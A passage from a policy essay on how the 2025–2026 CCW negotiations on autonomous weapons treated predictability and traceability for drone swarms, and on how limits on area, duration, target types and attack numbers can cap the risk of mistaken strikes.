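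In 2021 the ICRC recommended that states rule out unpredictable autonomous weapons. The ban, as Blanchard and colleagues quote it, would cover weapons designed or used so that "their effects cannot be sufficiently understood, predicted and explained". This wording doesn't mention swarms, but it applies whatever makes a weapon unpredictable. The ban's scope depends largely on what counts as "sufficiently". Blanchard and colleagues object that predictability is a matter of degree, so it is hard to say where the ban would start. They add that a highly unpredictable weapon might be acceptable if it could do hardly any damage.

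The negotiators' December 2025 text would prohibit the use of autonomous weapons whose effects "cannot be anticipated and limited" as the law requires. It does not explicitly mention swarms, interaction between weapons or predictability. According to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 14, No. 1*, some participants complained in January 2026 that previously agreed language on predictability, reliability and traceability was missing.

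The language returned in the July 2026 draft. According to the ICRC, the draft required the functions that identify, select and engage targets to be "adequately predictable and reliable", and called for traceability and explainability. On 3 September, the day before the group was due to finish, the chair said that some delegations did not regard these as agreed legal terms, while many others considered the paragraph very important. He kept the paragraph and added clarifications, as recorded in the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026).

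Negotiators dropped the references to predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability on the last night of the Geneva talks on autonomous weapons. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) reports that the adopted text contains none of them, and names Russia and the United States among the states that weakened it. The United States wanted flexibility, including on human judgement, according to Reuters' *States reach agreement at autonomous weapons talks in Geneva*. Austria later regretted that a few delegations had introduced fundamental changes at the last minute, but still saw a solid basis for negotiations.

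The objection to "predictability" has some merit. Without a definition, a rule requiring predictability could ban a swarm whose drones merely choose their own routes, or allow one whose maker can forecast an unacceptable number of mistakes. "Anticipated and limited" is arguably the better test, because it applies to a swarm's effects and requires limits on them. The loss of traceability is harder to defend for swarms. A requirement to record messages between units would have addressed the evidence problem directly, although the record might still not explain the strike.

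The December text describes an autonomous weapon as "a functionally integrated combination of one or more weapons and technological components". A swarm fits that description as a single system, but a state could also treat each drone as its own system. If a rule allowed two attacks per system, a swarm of 40 drones could then make 80 attacks instead of two.

On the final day, according to the United Nations transcript, the chair also distinguished a specific group of targets that people have chosen, such as a particular formation, from a category within which the system decides what to attack. A weapon that selects targets from a category remains within the definition, so a swarm sent to find any launcher in the valley would be covered. The distinction suggests that a swarm sent against six launchers that officers have identified might fall outside the definition, even if the drones decide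 among themselves which of them attacks each launcher.

The Seventh Review Conference of the CCW ended early on 21 November 2026. States agreed to spend two years developing an instrument on autonomous weapons, but did not agree to make it legally binding. The expert group is to recommend what legal form it should take, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026). The United States, Russia and Israel opposed binding commitments, while nearly 100 countries had wanted a treaty quickly, according to The News International's *UN talks fail to ban AI 'Killer Robots'* (2026). Because any single state can block a decision, the outcome mostly reflects what the most reluctant states would accept.

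The ICRC regretted the missed opportunity and repeated its call for a binding ban on unpredictable autonomous weapons. Until states agree on new rules, the existing law of armed conflict applies to swarms as it does to every other weapon.

### Limits in place of foresight

The December text relies heavily on limits that states would set on the types of targets, duration, area and number of attacks that a system can carry out autonomously. These limits let a commander cap the danger without knowing what each drone will do, but some can be trusted more than others.

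Limits on area and duration both reduce the number of civilian vehicles exposed to the swarm, and their effects multiply. Suppose that 20 civilian vehicles an hour use the valley road and that the swarm attacks one in 1,000 of them by mistake. A five-hour mission exposes 100 vehicles, so the commander should expect one wrong strike in ten missions. If the drones cover only half the traffic for one hour, they expose ten vehicles, and the commander should expect one wrong strike in a hundred missions. A shorter mission also leaves less time for the commander's information to go out of date, which was the problem with the bus.

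The reduction depends on the one-in-1,000 figure, which comes from tests and may be wrong. An area without civilians, such as a cleared stretch of sea, avoids reliance on that figure as long as civilians stay out.

Limits on target types are less reliable than they look because they depend on software to recognise the targets. The valley drones were restricted to attacking launchers, but they hit a minibus that their software had misidentified as one. The ICRC's proposal to allow attacks only on objects that are military by nature would prevent the mistake with the bus, whose role had changed, but not the mistake with the pipes.

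A limit on the number of attacks holds whatever information the drones have, if something enforces it. Having the drones count attacks in flight is risky because messages can get lost. If the limit is six, two drones may each count their own attack as the sixth. A simpler method is to put warheads on only six of the 40 drones and let the rest search. Blanchard and colleagues note that a machine's hardware and software limit how unpredictable it can be, and leaving out the warhead is one such hardware limit.

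The December text does not separately limit the number of units. A maximum would not be enough for a swarm, because a smaller group can behave worse than a larger one. It would make more sense to approve only the sizes the manufacturer has tested, and to require a plan for when losses take the group below the smallest tested size.

These limits also make it easier to say who was at fault. If a drone attacks outside its area or after its time limit, investigators can look for a failure in the safeguard and question the people who built or maintained that safeguard. If it hits a minibus inside the area, they can ask what the commander knew about traffic on the road, what error rate the manufacturer had reported, and who approved the threshold. They can do all this without working out which of 936,000 messages led to the strike.
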